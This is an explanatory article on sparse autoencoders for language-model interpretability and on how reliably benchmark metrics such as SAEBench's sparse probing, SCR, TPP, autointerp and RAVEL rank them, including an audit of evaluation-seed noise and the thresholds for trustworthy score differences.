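# How Reliable Are the Metrics That Rank Sparse Autoencoders?

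## Why sparse autoencoder metrics need checking

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, the language model turns every token into an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number rarely has a meaning a person could name, because it responds to many unrelated concepts. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope that each direction matches one concept the model uses. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, use SAEs to find these concepts and sometimes to edit them.

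Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model actually uses, though. Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE therefore cannot check its directions against the correct concepts, and have to support it with indirect scores. Over 2025 and 2026, several groups began to test those scores.

### From activations to latents

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and only a few features are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as a sum,

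x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the activation vector, the f's are the feature directions, and most of the strengths a are zero. Training supplies only the vectors x. The SAE has to recover both the directions and the strengths, and it has two parts for the job, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. The latent's row in the encoder matrix W_enc, together with its bias, determines when it fires, and its column in the decoder matrix W_dec gives the direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The function σ sets most latents to zero; the oldest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. Training then looks for weights that make this loss small:

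L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the latents' sizes, so it grows with latent activity. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents that fire per input, and several newer designs set L0 directly and drop the penalty.

For example, suppose an SAE for two-dimensional activations has three latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with zero biases, and σ keeps only the largest value. For the input x = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. σ keeps the 2.0, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction from one latent. But 1.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂ gives the same vector from two latents. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.20 for the one-latent reconstruction and 0.28 for the two-latent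 one, so training favors using one latent.

Five architectures recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they keep the latents sparse. The standard L1 SAE uses ReLU and the loss above. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so inputs use k latents on average, but a single input may use more or fewer. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the input by itself, which pushes broad concepts into the small inner ones. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing the direction that best fits what the earlier picks left over. All but Matching Pursuit compute their latents in a single pass. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls this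 amortized inference and notes that it can struggle when features overlap.

### What reconstruction error leaves open

Suppose the model in the toy case really had two features, along d₁ and d₂, and both fired. Then the sparser account would be wrong, and the reconstruction error would not reveal this because it is zero either way. More data would help if each feature sometimes fired without the other. But in many pairs of concepts, one never occurs without the other. Every pig is a mammal, for example, and the word "short" always starts with S. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) use the second case to explain feature absorption in their launch post for the benchmark suite *SAEBench*. An SAE can activate one fewer latent on "short" by folding "starts with S" into its latent for that word, so that the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on it. Reconstruction is as good as before and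 L0 is lower, so the change lowers the loss, but anyone who reads the latent as "starts with S" now has a detector with arbitrary exceptions.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the later paper on the same suite, notes that in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly but would explain nothing.

Experiments with synthetic data also show that SAEs with the same reconstruction score can differ widely in how many correct features they learn. Korznikov's group drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 of them active at a time with long-tailed frequencies, and gave four SAE architectures the correct width and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK, which keeps exactly k latents on every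 input, recovered 43%.

SAE architectures that reconstruct better can even have worse latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), another synthetic test, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but had poor latents, while Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best latents. The true features of real language models are unknown, but metrics can disagree there too. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports SAEs that preserve the model's predictions about equally well but differ markedly on other tests.

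### SAEBench and the small gains it certifies

In the post launching SAEBench, Adam Karvonen's team wrote, "We don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Without ground truth, the field had settled on reconstruction at a given sparsity as its proxy metric. SAEBench was an attempt to replace that one weak proxy with a range of them. Karvonen and Can Rager led the project, with colleagues from Decode Research, University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere. The beta came out in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

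The suite has eight metrics. Three of them measure reconstruction, absorption and the unlearning of dangerous knowledge. Sparse probing classifies a concept from only the few most informative latents, and autointerp scores how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) both delete latents and check whether this impairs a classifier only in the intended way. RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing its others. The team tested more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics in the usual sparsity range, but the old proxy would have hidden this because they reconstructed slightly worse.

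Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be "deterministic and reproducible". They also acknowledged that some scores were noisy, because there are few labelled concepts, and that architectures differed little on sparse probing. They counted SCR among the metrics that showed clear differences, with hierarchical SAEs ahead by 30–40%.

Papers now use these scores to argue for new architectures. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) bases its case on five SAEBench metrics, including SCR and TPP. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its variant matches or improves several scores, particularly absorption and RAVEL, though autointerp drops sharply at the lowest sparsities. *Aligned Training* (2026) dismisses reconstruction as a proxy and uses SCR to show that its features are useful, which assumes that SCR is more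 than a proxy.

SAE variants are cheap to train. In the LessWrong comments on *SAEBench*, the benchmark's launch post (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), Karvonen estimated that one dollar of computing buys six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Because training is so cheap, benchmark results largely determine which ideas survive. Chanin (2026), who co-authored SAEBench, describes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* how each paper bases a small comparison on proxy metrics and later work builds on whichever variant won, so that if the proxies rank variants badly, effort accumulates on the wrong ones.

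Some papers are more careful. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares its SAE with the one it started from on eight probing tasks and finds that every difference is within 0.3 percentage points. It treats that as about the size of the probe's seed noise and claims no gain in interpretability. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its new SAE beats the available baselines on SAEBench's sparse probing, but only marginally on a larger collection of 113 probing datasets. The larger collection comes from a paper that did much to make SAE measurement matter more.

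### Supervised probes against SAE probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if SAEs find a model's concepts, they should help with some practical task that is hard to fake. They chose probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect, say, whether a headline made the front page. For the SAE probe, they took the activation at the last token of each prompt, ran it through a released SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods on the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

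A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will overstate how well SAEs perform. To avoid this, the team used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raised the test score of the chosen method. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. This was expected because extra structure helps least when data is plentiful. The team then made the data scarce or unbalanced and still found no meaningful improvement. With corrupted labels and with shifted test data, where validation scores are unreliable, they compared single probes directly, and plain logistic regression did better on average than the SAE probe.

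One SAE latent that apparently detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) but 0.64 on prompts translated into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent tracked an English expression, so describing it as a concept was too generous.

The paper also offers a possible explanation for an earlier, more favourable result from Anthropic. There, SAE probes used every token of the prompt, and the baseline pooled tokens in a way that works poorly for raw activations. When Kantamneni's team pooled their SAE latents over all tokens but kept last-token baselines, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When they added a baseline that could also attend to every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

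The same paper reports evidence on the other side. On a standard grammar dataset, one latent did considerably better than the baseline on the sentences that human annotators seem to have mislabelled. The paper also describes its study as a single data point, because probing is still a proxy and even a perfect list of the model's features might help a classifier only a little.

A side result from Kantamneni's team raises the most doubt about the metrics. The team probed with SAEs that Karvonen's group had trained, covering eight architectures released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Either the architectures had improved in ways that probing does not detect, or the field had been raising scores on metrics that do not measure improvement.

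Later work has not settled the question. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in 2025 and made SAE research a lower priority. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random weights come close to fully trained ones on several standard metrics. But in October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues (including Chanin) reported that their new model beats all the SAEs they compared it with on sparse probing and RAVEL, and that it keeps improving as it gets wider while the others level off. The baselines they list are other sparse coding models, so their result does not change the earlier comparison with plain logistic regression.

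### Five requirements for a metric

Chanin's audit, from May 2026, starts from the observation that one can test a metric without knowing a language model's true features, because a good metric would have to behave in certain ways regardless. He lists five:

1. It tracks ground truth. Where someone does know the true features, as in synthetic data, a better SAE gets a higher score.
2. It rises through training. A score that steadily falls as the SAE trains is responding to something other than quality.
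3. It has low reseed noise. The same SAE on the same data gets the same score whatever random seed the evaluation uses.
4. It discriminates. Differences between SAEs are much larger than the score's jitter from one checkpoint to the next.
5. It is internally consistent. The ranking stays put under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents a test deletes.

Most of these requirements are hard to dispute, but two rest on assumptions. Requiring scores to rise during training assumes that training improves the property being measured. The loss rewards absorption, so some properties could plausibly get worse for a while, though a metric that scores an untrained SAE above a finished one is harder to excuse. Internal consistency depends on which settings count as interchangeable. Karvonen's paper says that the right number of latents for a probe depends on the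 use: one if a person will read it, several if the aim is to understand how the model spreads out a concept. Rankings at one and at five latents could then differ without either being wrong. The case is clearer for SCR and TPP. The SAEBench paper presents results for 20 deleted latents and reports similar trends from 5 to 50, while Chanin takes 10 as the canonical number. If the trends are similar, the choice should not change which SAE scores highest.

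The list draws on an older distinction between reliability, meaning that a score repeats, and validity, meaning that the score reflects quality. A metric can have one without the other. Suppose someone scored SAEs by the first number in the decoder matrix, and SAE A got 0.031 and SAE B got −0.012 under every evaluation seed. The scores would have no noise, separate A from B clearly, and involve no settings to disagree about, but they would have nothing to do with concepts. Noise is the milder fault because averaging over repeated scorings reduces it, while averaging cannot make an invalid score reflect quality.

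In the beta of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than other types. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their training recipe, and ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption. They believe the early result came from a high share of dead latents, which never fire. Rescoring the original SAEs with new seeds would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion.

Chanin could not check all five requirements on one set of SAEs, or panel. Measuring reseed noise means scoring one SAE many times, while testing discrimination requires several SAEs that differ in quality, and checking the rise through training requires their checkpoints. Ground truth exists only on synthetic panels, where someone has planted the features. Autointerp and RAVEL cannot run there, because autointerp needs real text to describe and RAVEL needs a real language model to intervene on. Rescoring a synthetic panel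 at every checkpoint could cover all five requirements for sparse probing, SCR and TPP, but it would measure the noise on generated tasks. A researcher who compares two SAEs on Gemma needs to know how much the scores vary on SAEBench's own text datasets.

Chanin used three separate panels of SAEs: released SAEs that he scored repeatedly, synthetic SAEs with known features, and SAEs saved at intervals during training. The evidence that autointerp and RAVEL are valid is weaker, because it comes only from checking whether their scores rise with training and collapse on SAEs that he broke on purpose.

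## How the six audited metrics produce a score

All six metrics in Chanin's audit start by running text through a language model and using the SAE's encoder to turn the activations at one layer into latents. They differ in what happens to the latents next.

### Sparse probing

Karvonen and colleagues made 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets: short biographies, Amazon product reviews, European Parliament documents in several languages, source code from GitHub, and news articles. Each task asks whether a text belongs to one class, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. A task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and the evaluation reads at most 128 tokens of each. It computes a score in four steps:

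1. The encoder computes the latents for every token, and the evaluation averages each latent over the text.
2. For each latent, the evaluation takes the difference between its average on texts in the class and its average on the rest. It keeps the k latents with the largest differences.
3. It fits a logistic regression to those k latents.
4. It measures the classifier's accuracy on the test texts.

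SAEBench reports this accuracy for k = 1, 2 and 5 but focuses on k = 1, where the accuracy depends on a single latent.

The rule in step 2 can miss the best latent. Suppose latent A averages 3.0 on French texts and 2.0 on the others, with a lot of overlap, while latent B fires at about 0.4 on every French text and never on the others. At k = 1 the rule picks A, because A's difference in means is 1.0 and B's is only about 0.4, although B would classify every text correctly. The score therefore reflects the selection rule as well as the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues kept the rule because it is simple and earlier work had found it about as good as more complex ones.

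Some of the tasks also need little understanding of the text. Karvonen's team got 94% accuracy when they probed the full activation vectors of Pythia-1B, a small language model, and 84% when they probed the same model with random, untrained weights.

### sae-probes

The maintainers of SAEBench added sae-probes after the SAEBench paper came out. It packages the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, with its 113 datasets. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team chose a wide range of difficult datasets to avoid "street-lighting effects", which means searching only where it is easy to look.

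The procedure is otherwise close to sparse probing, but its logistic regression has an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the classifier's weights and pushes the less useful ones to zero. Cross-validation sets the penalty's strength by repeatedly holding out part of the training data and picking the strength that works best on the held-out parts. Karvonen and colleagues describe their own probe only as a logistic regression and give no regularisation setting.

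*SAE Probes Benchmark*, the package's documentation, describes versions with scarce or unbalanced data but recommends the ordinary version for benchmarking. The package saves a separate result for each dataset, so a researcher can compare two SAEs on each one. The extra datasets add little running time. *SAE Bench*, the documentation for the whole suite, lists about five minutes per SAE for sae-probes and three for sparse probing, after a one-time setup.

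Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the six metrics, and he credits its larger number of datasets (113, against 5 for sparse probing) and its cross-validated regularisation. But he reports no experiment that varies only one of these. He says he tried different probe regularisers in exploratory runs, but left those runs out because they did not change his overall findings. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the 113 datasets with sparse probing's classifier, and the 5 datasets with the cross-validated one.

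Comparing 113 datasets with 5 also overstates the difference, because the five datasets supply 35 tasks. If each task added independent noise of the same size, going from 35 tasks to 113 would reduce the noise in the average by a factor of √(113/35), or about 1.8. If the scores for all tasks from one dataset rose and fell together, the factor would be √(113/5), or about 4.8. At k = 1, the noise Chanin measured is about nine times lower for sae-probes, though he estimated it from only five scorings per metric. Regularisation is unlikely to explain the rest of the reduction, since a classifier with one latent has only one weight to shrink.

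Other explanations are possible. Sparse probing averages latents over the whole text, while Kantamneni's team read only the last token, and their own experiments showed that this choice can change which method wins. A new evaluation seed may also change less in sae-probes. Using many datasets does not guarantee a steady score. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Leo Gao's group called their own probing metric "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets.

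### Spurious Correlation Removal

SCR tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately introduce that concept through the training data. In one of their eight tasks, they train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using a training set where every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier can rely on gender as well as profession. They test it on a balanced set with all four combinations, where relying on gender causes mistakes. Four of the tasks pair professions like this. The other four pair product categories in Amazon reviews, where the unwanted concept is whether the review is positive.

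Karvonen's team train another probe to predict gender, then rank the latents for deletion by attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributes to that probe's output. For a linear probe, a latent's contribution is its value times the dot product of its decoder direction and the probe's weights. The team then set to zero the N latents with the largest contributions, positive or negative.

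The classifier reads activation vectors, so this change has to go through the decoder. The evaluation decodes the remaining latents and adds back the original reconstruction error, x − x̂. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the deleted latents cancels out, and the classifier receives

x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over the deleted latents, zᵢ is a latent's value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Since the error is back in place, a poor reconstruction does not lower the score by itself.

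The score compares three accuracies at predicting profession:

S_SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_ref − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe before the deletion, and A_abl is its accuracy afterwards. A_ref belongs to an unbiased reference probe, which Karvonen's team train directly on profession. Suppose the biased probe scores 0.62, rises to 0.71 after the deletion, and the reference probe scores 0.92. Then

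S_SCR = (0.71 − 0.62) / (0.92 − 0.62) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

so deleting the latents closed 30% of the gap. If the deletion also removed information about profession, accuracy could fall below 0.62 and the score would be negative.

The division makes SCR sensitive to details that have nothing to do with the SAE. In this example, ten more correct answers on a test set of 1,000 would raise the score by 0.033. If the biased probe had started at 0.80 because it relied less on gender, the same nine-point gain would give a score of 0.09 / 0.12 = 0.75. How much a probe relies on gender depends partly on how it is trained. By default, it trains for 20 passes through 4,000 texts in batches of 16, with an L1 penalty of 0.001. Chanin warns that the batch size and the penalty both affect the score.

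### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs datasets in which a researcher can make two labels coincide, while TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which Karvonen and colleagues cite for the full account of TPP, aims to use concept removal to measure SAE progress, not to improve concept removal itself.

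SAEBench uses five professions from the biographies and five product categories from Amazon. Within each group, it trains one probe per class to tell that class from the others. For each class, it then finds the N latents that contribute most to the class's probe, counting only contributions towards the class. It deletes these latents as SCR does and measures the accuracy of all five probes again.

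Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of probe j before any deletion, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the deletion of the latents for class i. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

S_TPP = mean over i = j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ)

With five classes, there are 5 pairs where i = j and 20 where i ≠ j. Suppose that deleting a class's latents lowers the accuracy of its own probe from 0.95 to 0.80 and lowers the accuracy of the other probes by 0.02 on average. A good SAE should do this, but the formula gives −0.15 − (−0.02) = −0.13. Reported scores are positive, and Chanin describes TPP as the drop for the intended probe minus the average drop for the others, which gives +0.13. The formula in the paper therefore seems to have the wrong sign.

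Chanin also writes in the appendix that the TPP probes read SAE latents, whereas Karvonen and colleagues write in the SAEBench paper that they train the probes on the language model's activations. The SAEBench account must be right, because TPP scores collapse when Chanin shuffles the decoder. If the probes read latents, shuffling could not change the score, since deleting a latent would have the same effect whatever direction the decoder gave it. The collapse is expected if the probes receive x′.

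The appendix differs from the SAEBench paper in smaller ways too. It lists four professions instead of five, and it describes SCR as ranking latents by the difference in their average activation instead of by attribution. These are probably mistakes in the description, since Chanin ran SAEBench's own evaluations and his average scores for one released SAE are close to the published ones.

SCR and TPP both set latents to zero, which Karvonen and colleagues chose as a demanding test. Setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the evaluation has found nearly all the latents that carry it, whereas pushing a few latents to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even if the SAE spreads the concept over many others. An SAE that spreads "accountant" over 200 latents will therefore score poorly when N is 10, even if none of those latents relates to dentists.

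### Autointerp

Autointerp picks 1,000 non-dead latents at random and uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe and test them. For each latent, the prompt contains texts on which the latent fires most strongly, plus a sample weighted towards stronger firing. The tokens where the latent fires are highlighted, and the model writes a description.

A separate prompt then gives the model this description and 14 unlabelled texts in random order. Two are texts on which the latent fires most strongly, two come from a sample that favours stronger firing, and ten are random. The model predicts which of the 14 texts make the latent fire, and the score is the accuracy of its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judgements correlated with human ones.

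Most latents rarely fire on the ten random texts, so a judge that always answered "none" would be right on about 10 of the 14 texts and score 0.71. A gap of 0.03 between two SAEs is therefore about a tenth of the range from 0.71 to a perfect score of 1. Autointerp also skips dead latents, so an SAE could score well even if most of its latents were dead.

### RAVEL

In a typical RAVEL test, the evaluation edits latents to make the language model answer as if Paris were in Japan, but still answer that people in Paris speak French. SAEBench tests the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, since the test makes little sense when the model gets the original fact wrong.

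To make the change, the evaluation encodes the last token of "Paris" and of "Tokyo" and copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris. It decodes the result and puts it back into the model, which completes the prompt. A mask with one entry per latent determines which values to copy. SAEBench trains this mask on 7,000 examples. Half reward changing the intended attribute, and half reward leaving the others alone. In the December 2024 post by Karvonen and colleagues, a probe selected the latents instead, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

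On 3,000 test examples, the cause score measures how often the intended change succeeds, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The disentangle score, which is the one Chanin focuses on, is their average:

disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

Chanin's appendix switches the meanings of "isolation" and "disentangle", but his numbers fit this formula. For one SAE, he reports 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, which average to his disentangle score of 0.706. For comparison, Karvonen's team got 0.87 from a method that also learns its own directions for the edit.

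RAVEL does not add the reconstruction error back, because Karvonen and colleagues found that doing so often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. An SAE that reconstructs activations poorly can therefore lose points on RAVEL, a penalty that SCR and TPP largely prevent.

### Where randomness and the decoder enter

| Metric | Part of the SAE | What a new evaluation seed can change |
|---|---|---|
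| Sparse probing | Encoder only | The sample of texts and the fitted classifier |
| sae-probes | Encoder only | Data splits, including those for cross-validation |
| SCR | Encoder and decoder | The sample of texts, the probes and so the choice of latents |
| TPP | Encoder and decoder | The sample of texts, the class probes and so the choice of latents |
| Autointerp | Encoder only | The 1,000 latents, the test texts and the language model's output |
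| RAVEL | Encoder and decoder | The training examples and the mask |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp depend only on when latents fire and how strongly. A method that improved only the decoder's directions would not raise any of these three scores. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder, which left all three almost unchanged.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted deterministic metrics, and fixing the evaluation seed makes a score easier to repeat. But the score still depends on one particular draw of texts, latents and training order. In SCR and TPP, one random step also affects the next, because a slightly different probe can rank the latents differently and the evaluation then deletes different ones. When N is 10, changing even one of the deleted latents can affect the score.

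SAEBench's default settings can hide some of this noise. According to the *SAE Bench* documentation, some evaluations save the language model's activations and reuse them. Someone who rescored an SAE with a new seed could therefore reuse the old texts without noticing, so Chanin turned this feature off. The documentation also recommends using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because changing it can slightly alter the results of steps such as training a mask. Researchers with larger graphics cards may well raise it to save time.

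For autointerp, Chanin also ran a version with the same 1,000 latents under every evaluation seed, to separate the noise from the language model from the noise of sampling latents. Fixing the latents works for rescoring one SAE but not for comparing two, because latent 17 in one has no particular connection to latent 17 in the other. Chanin suggests developing a reproducible method for choosing latents that would carry over between training runs.

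### The metrics that Chanin left out

Chanin did not audit SAEBench's unlearning, absorption and meta-structure metrics. He left out unlearning because it needs chat models, while the other evaluations and most research on SAE training use base models. The unlearning metric might not have done well in the audit, because SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE and reports the strongest unlearning among those that leave other knowledge almost intact. The results are noisy, so picking the best one will tend to overstate how good the SAE is.

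Chanin left out absorption and meta-structure (the structure among the latents) because each diagnoses a specific failure rather than rating an SAE's overall quality. The distinction is reasonable, but researchers do use absorption to argue for new architectures, and Karvonen and colleagues list it with SCR among the metrics that separate architectures most clearly. Chanin was the lead author of the paper that introduced absorption and helped implement it in SAEBench, but his audit gives no evidence about whether absorption scores are reliable.

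## Rescoring one autoencoder with new evaluation seeds

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each and gets 0.72 and 0.75. The gap means little if scoring the first SAE again could also give 0.75. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, compares this kind of repetition to measuring one object twice to find out how precise the ruler is. That study varied training seeds, while Chanin kept the SAE fixed and varied only the evaluation seed.

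Chanin's main test used an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and reads layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He ran every evaluation on it five times, with a new seed each time and without reusing saved activations. Since the SAE never changed, any spread in the scores had to come from the metric.

He repeated the test on three more SAEs: a narrower one from Gemma Scope with 16,000 latents, one for gpt2-small and one for Llama-3.1-8B. He ran RAVEL only on the two Gemma SAEs, because SAEBench's version has no datasets for other models. The whole study cost $30 in OpenAI fees and took about 40 hours on an H100 graphics card. Each full scoring of an SAE took about two hours on average, which gives researchers a reason to score each SAE only once.

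### Standard deviation and coefficient of variation

Chanin summarises the five scores by their mean and their standard deviation s, which is roughly how far a typical score falls from the mean. He also divides one by the other to get the coefficient of variation (CV):

CV = s / mean

These are his results for the 65k Gemma Scope SAE. The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap between two single scores that he would trust.

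| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 1.2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.3% |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.5% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
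| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 2.8% |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 4.4% |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 6.2% |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 23% |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 2.8% |

The CV allows comparisons between metrics with different scales, but it can mislead when the mean is close to zero. As the mean shrinks toward zero, the CV grows without limit even if the noise stays the same. TPP has a standard deviation of 0.010 at both top-10 and top-500, but its CV is 39% at top-10 and 2.8% at top-500 because the means are 0.025 and 0.345. SCR scores can be negative, so their mean could be exactly zero, which would leave the CV undefined.

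For accuracy scores, the CV instead understates the noise. Karvonen and colleagues got about 0.65 on sparse probing by using single entries of the raw activation vector instead of latents. The 65k SAE's score of 0.722 at k = 1 is only 0.072 higher, so the standard deviation, which is 1.2% of the full score, is about 12% of the SAE's improvement over that baseline.

RAVEL's disentangle score is far steadier than the cause and isolation scores that it averages. The cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but Chanin measured 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in almost exactly opposite directions, with a correlation of about −0.99. A likely reason is the mask that RAVEL trains. If one evaluation seed leads to a mask that copies more latents from Tokyo to Paris, the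 model will more often place Paris in Japan, but it will also more often get the language wrong, so the average barely changes. A researcher who cares mainly about whether edits succeed would look at the cause score, where a gap has to reach 0.075.

### Deriving the minimum reliable difference

Chanin's threshold is based on how far apart the scores of two equally good SAEs could be by chance if each SAE were scored once.

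1. Let σ be the true standard deviation of a single score. Each score then has a variance of σ².
2. If the two scores are independent, their variances add. The difference A − B has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2.
3. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 95% of differences between equally good SAEs fall within 1.96 × σ√2, or about 2.77σ.
4. Nobody knows σ, so s has to replace it. Because s comes from only five scores, it could be too small, and the t-distribution corrects for this by using a larger multiplier. With five scores there are four degrees of freedom, and 1.96 becomes 2.776.

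The threshold is therefore

|Δ|* = t · s · √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose SAE A scores 0.351 on SCR top-500 and SAE B scores 0.421. Although B's score is 20% higher, the gap of 0.070 is below the threshold of 3.93 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086. Two scorings of the same SAE could easily differ by 0.070. If A and B scored 0.800 and 0.812 on sae-probes at k = 5, the gap would be only 0.012, but it would exceed that metric's threshold of 0.008.

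To check his setup for the audit, Chanin compared his average scores for the 16k Gemma Scope SAE with those published in SAEBench. On SCR top-500, he got 0.302, while SAEBench reported 0.344. If a paper reported a gain of 0.042 for a new architecture, that gain would be no larger than the difference between these two groups' scores for the same SAE.

The threshold limits false alarms to 5%, but a researcher can still miss a real improvement. If B were truly better than A by exactly the threshold, the measured gap would exceed it only about half the time. The 5% rate applies to one comparison planned in advance, so someone who tries ten variants and reports the largest gap will see false alarms more often.

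Chanin concludes that a single scoring with sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp or RAVEL disentangle is reliable "for almost any plausible comparison". This overstates the reliability of sparse probing at k = 1, the setting that SAEBench emphasises. The threshold there is 0.035, and architectures differ little, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged. SAEs differ much more on SCR top-10, which has a slightly lower threshold of 0.031. For example, the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope SAEs average 0.287 and 0.174 on it.

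Evaluation noise also cannot explain the 30–40% lead that Karvonen's group reported for hierarchical SAEs on SCR. At top-20, the 65k SAE scores 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008. A 30% lead over that score would be 0.079, more than twice the threshold of about 0.031. Any argument against SCR at these settings therefore needs a basis other than reseed noise.

Noise is a serious problem for TPP. At top-10, the canonical setting, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 0.039, while the SAE's score is 0.025, so the difference between this SAE and one that scored zero would be below the threshold.

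*SynthSAEBench* says in its abstract that benchmarks on language models are too noisy to differentiate architectural improvements. The rescoring results support this for TPP at small and moderate top-N, but sae-probes and RAVEL disentangle can resolve differences smaller than 0.01.

### Averaging over several evaluation seeds

A researcher can lower the threshold by scoring each SAE S times and comparing the averages. The variance of each average is σ²/S, and Chanin gives the formula

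|Δ|*ₛ = t · s · √(2/S)

where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. His appendix puts the result at roughly 1.6s for three evaluation seeds and 1.0s for five. But the formula does not give those numbers:

- For S = 3, t is 2.776 and √(2/3) is 0.816, so the threshold is about 2.3s.
- For S = 5, t is 2.306 and √(2/5) is 0.632, so the threshold is about 1.5s.

These corrected values were recalculated here and do not appear in the paper. Dividing t by √S without multiplying by √2 gives exactly the appendix's figures, so Chanin probably dropped the √2 by accident. The single-score thresholds in his main table include the √2 and are correct.

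The slip makes the appendix's thresholds too low. On SCR top-500 with three scorings per SAE, the correct threshold is 0.050, but the appendix's multiplier gives 0.035, so a researcher who saw a gap of 0.04 would wrongly accept it. In comparisons of equally good SAEs, the appendix's multipliers would produce false alarms about 12% of the time with three evaluation seeds and 14% with five, instead of the intended 5%.

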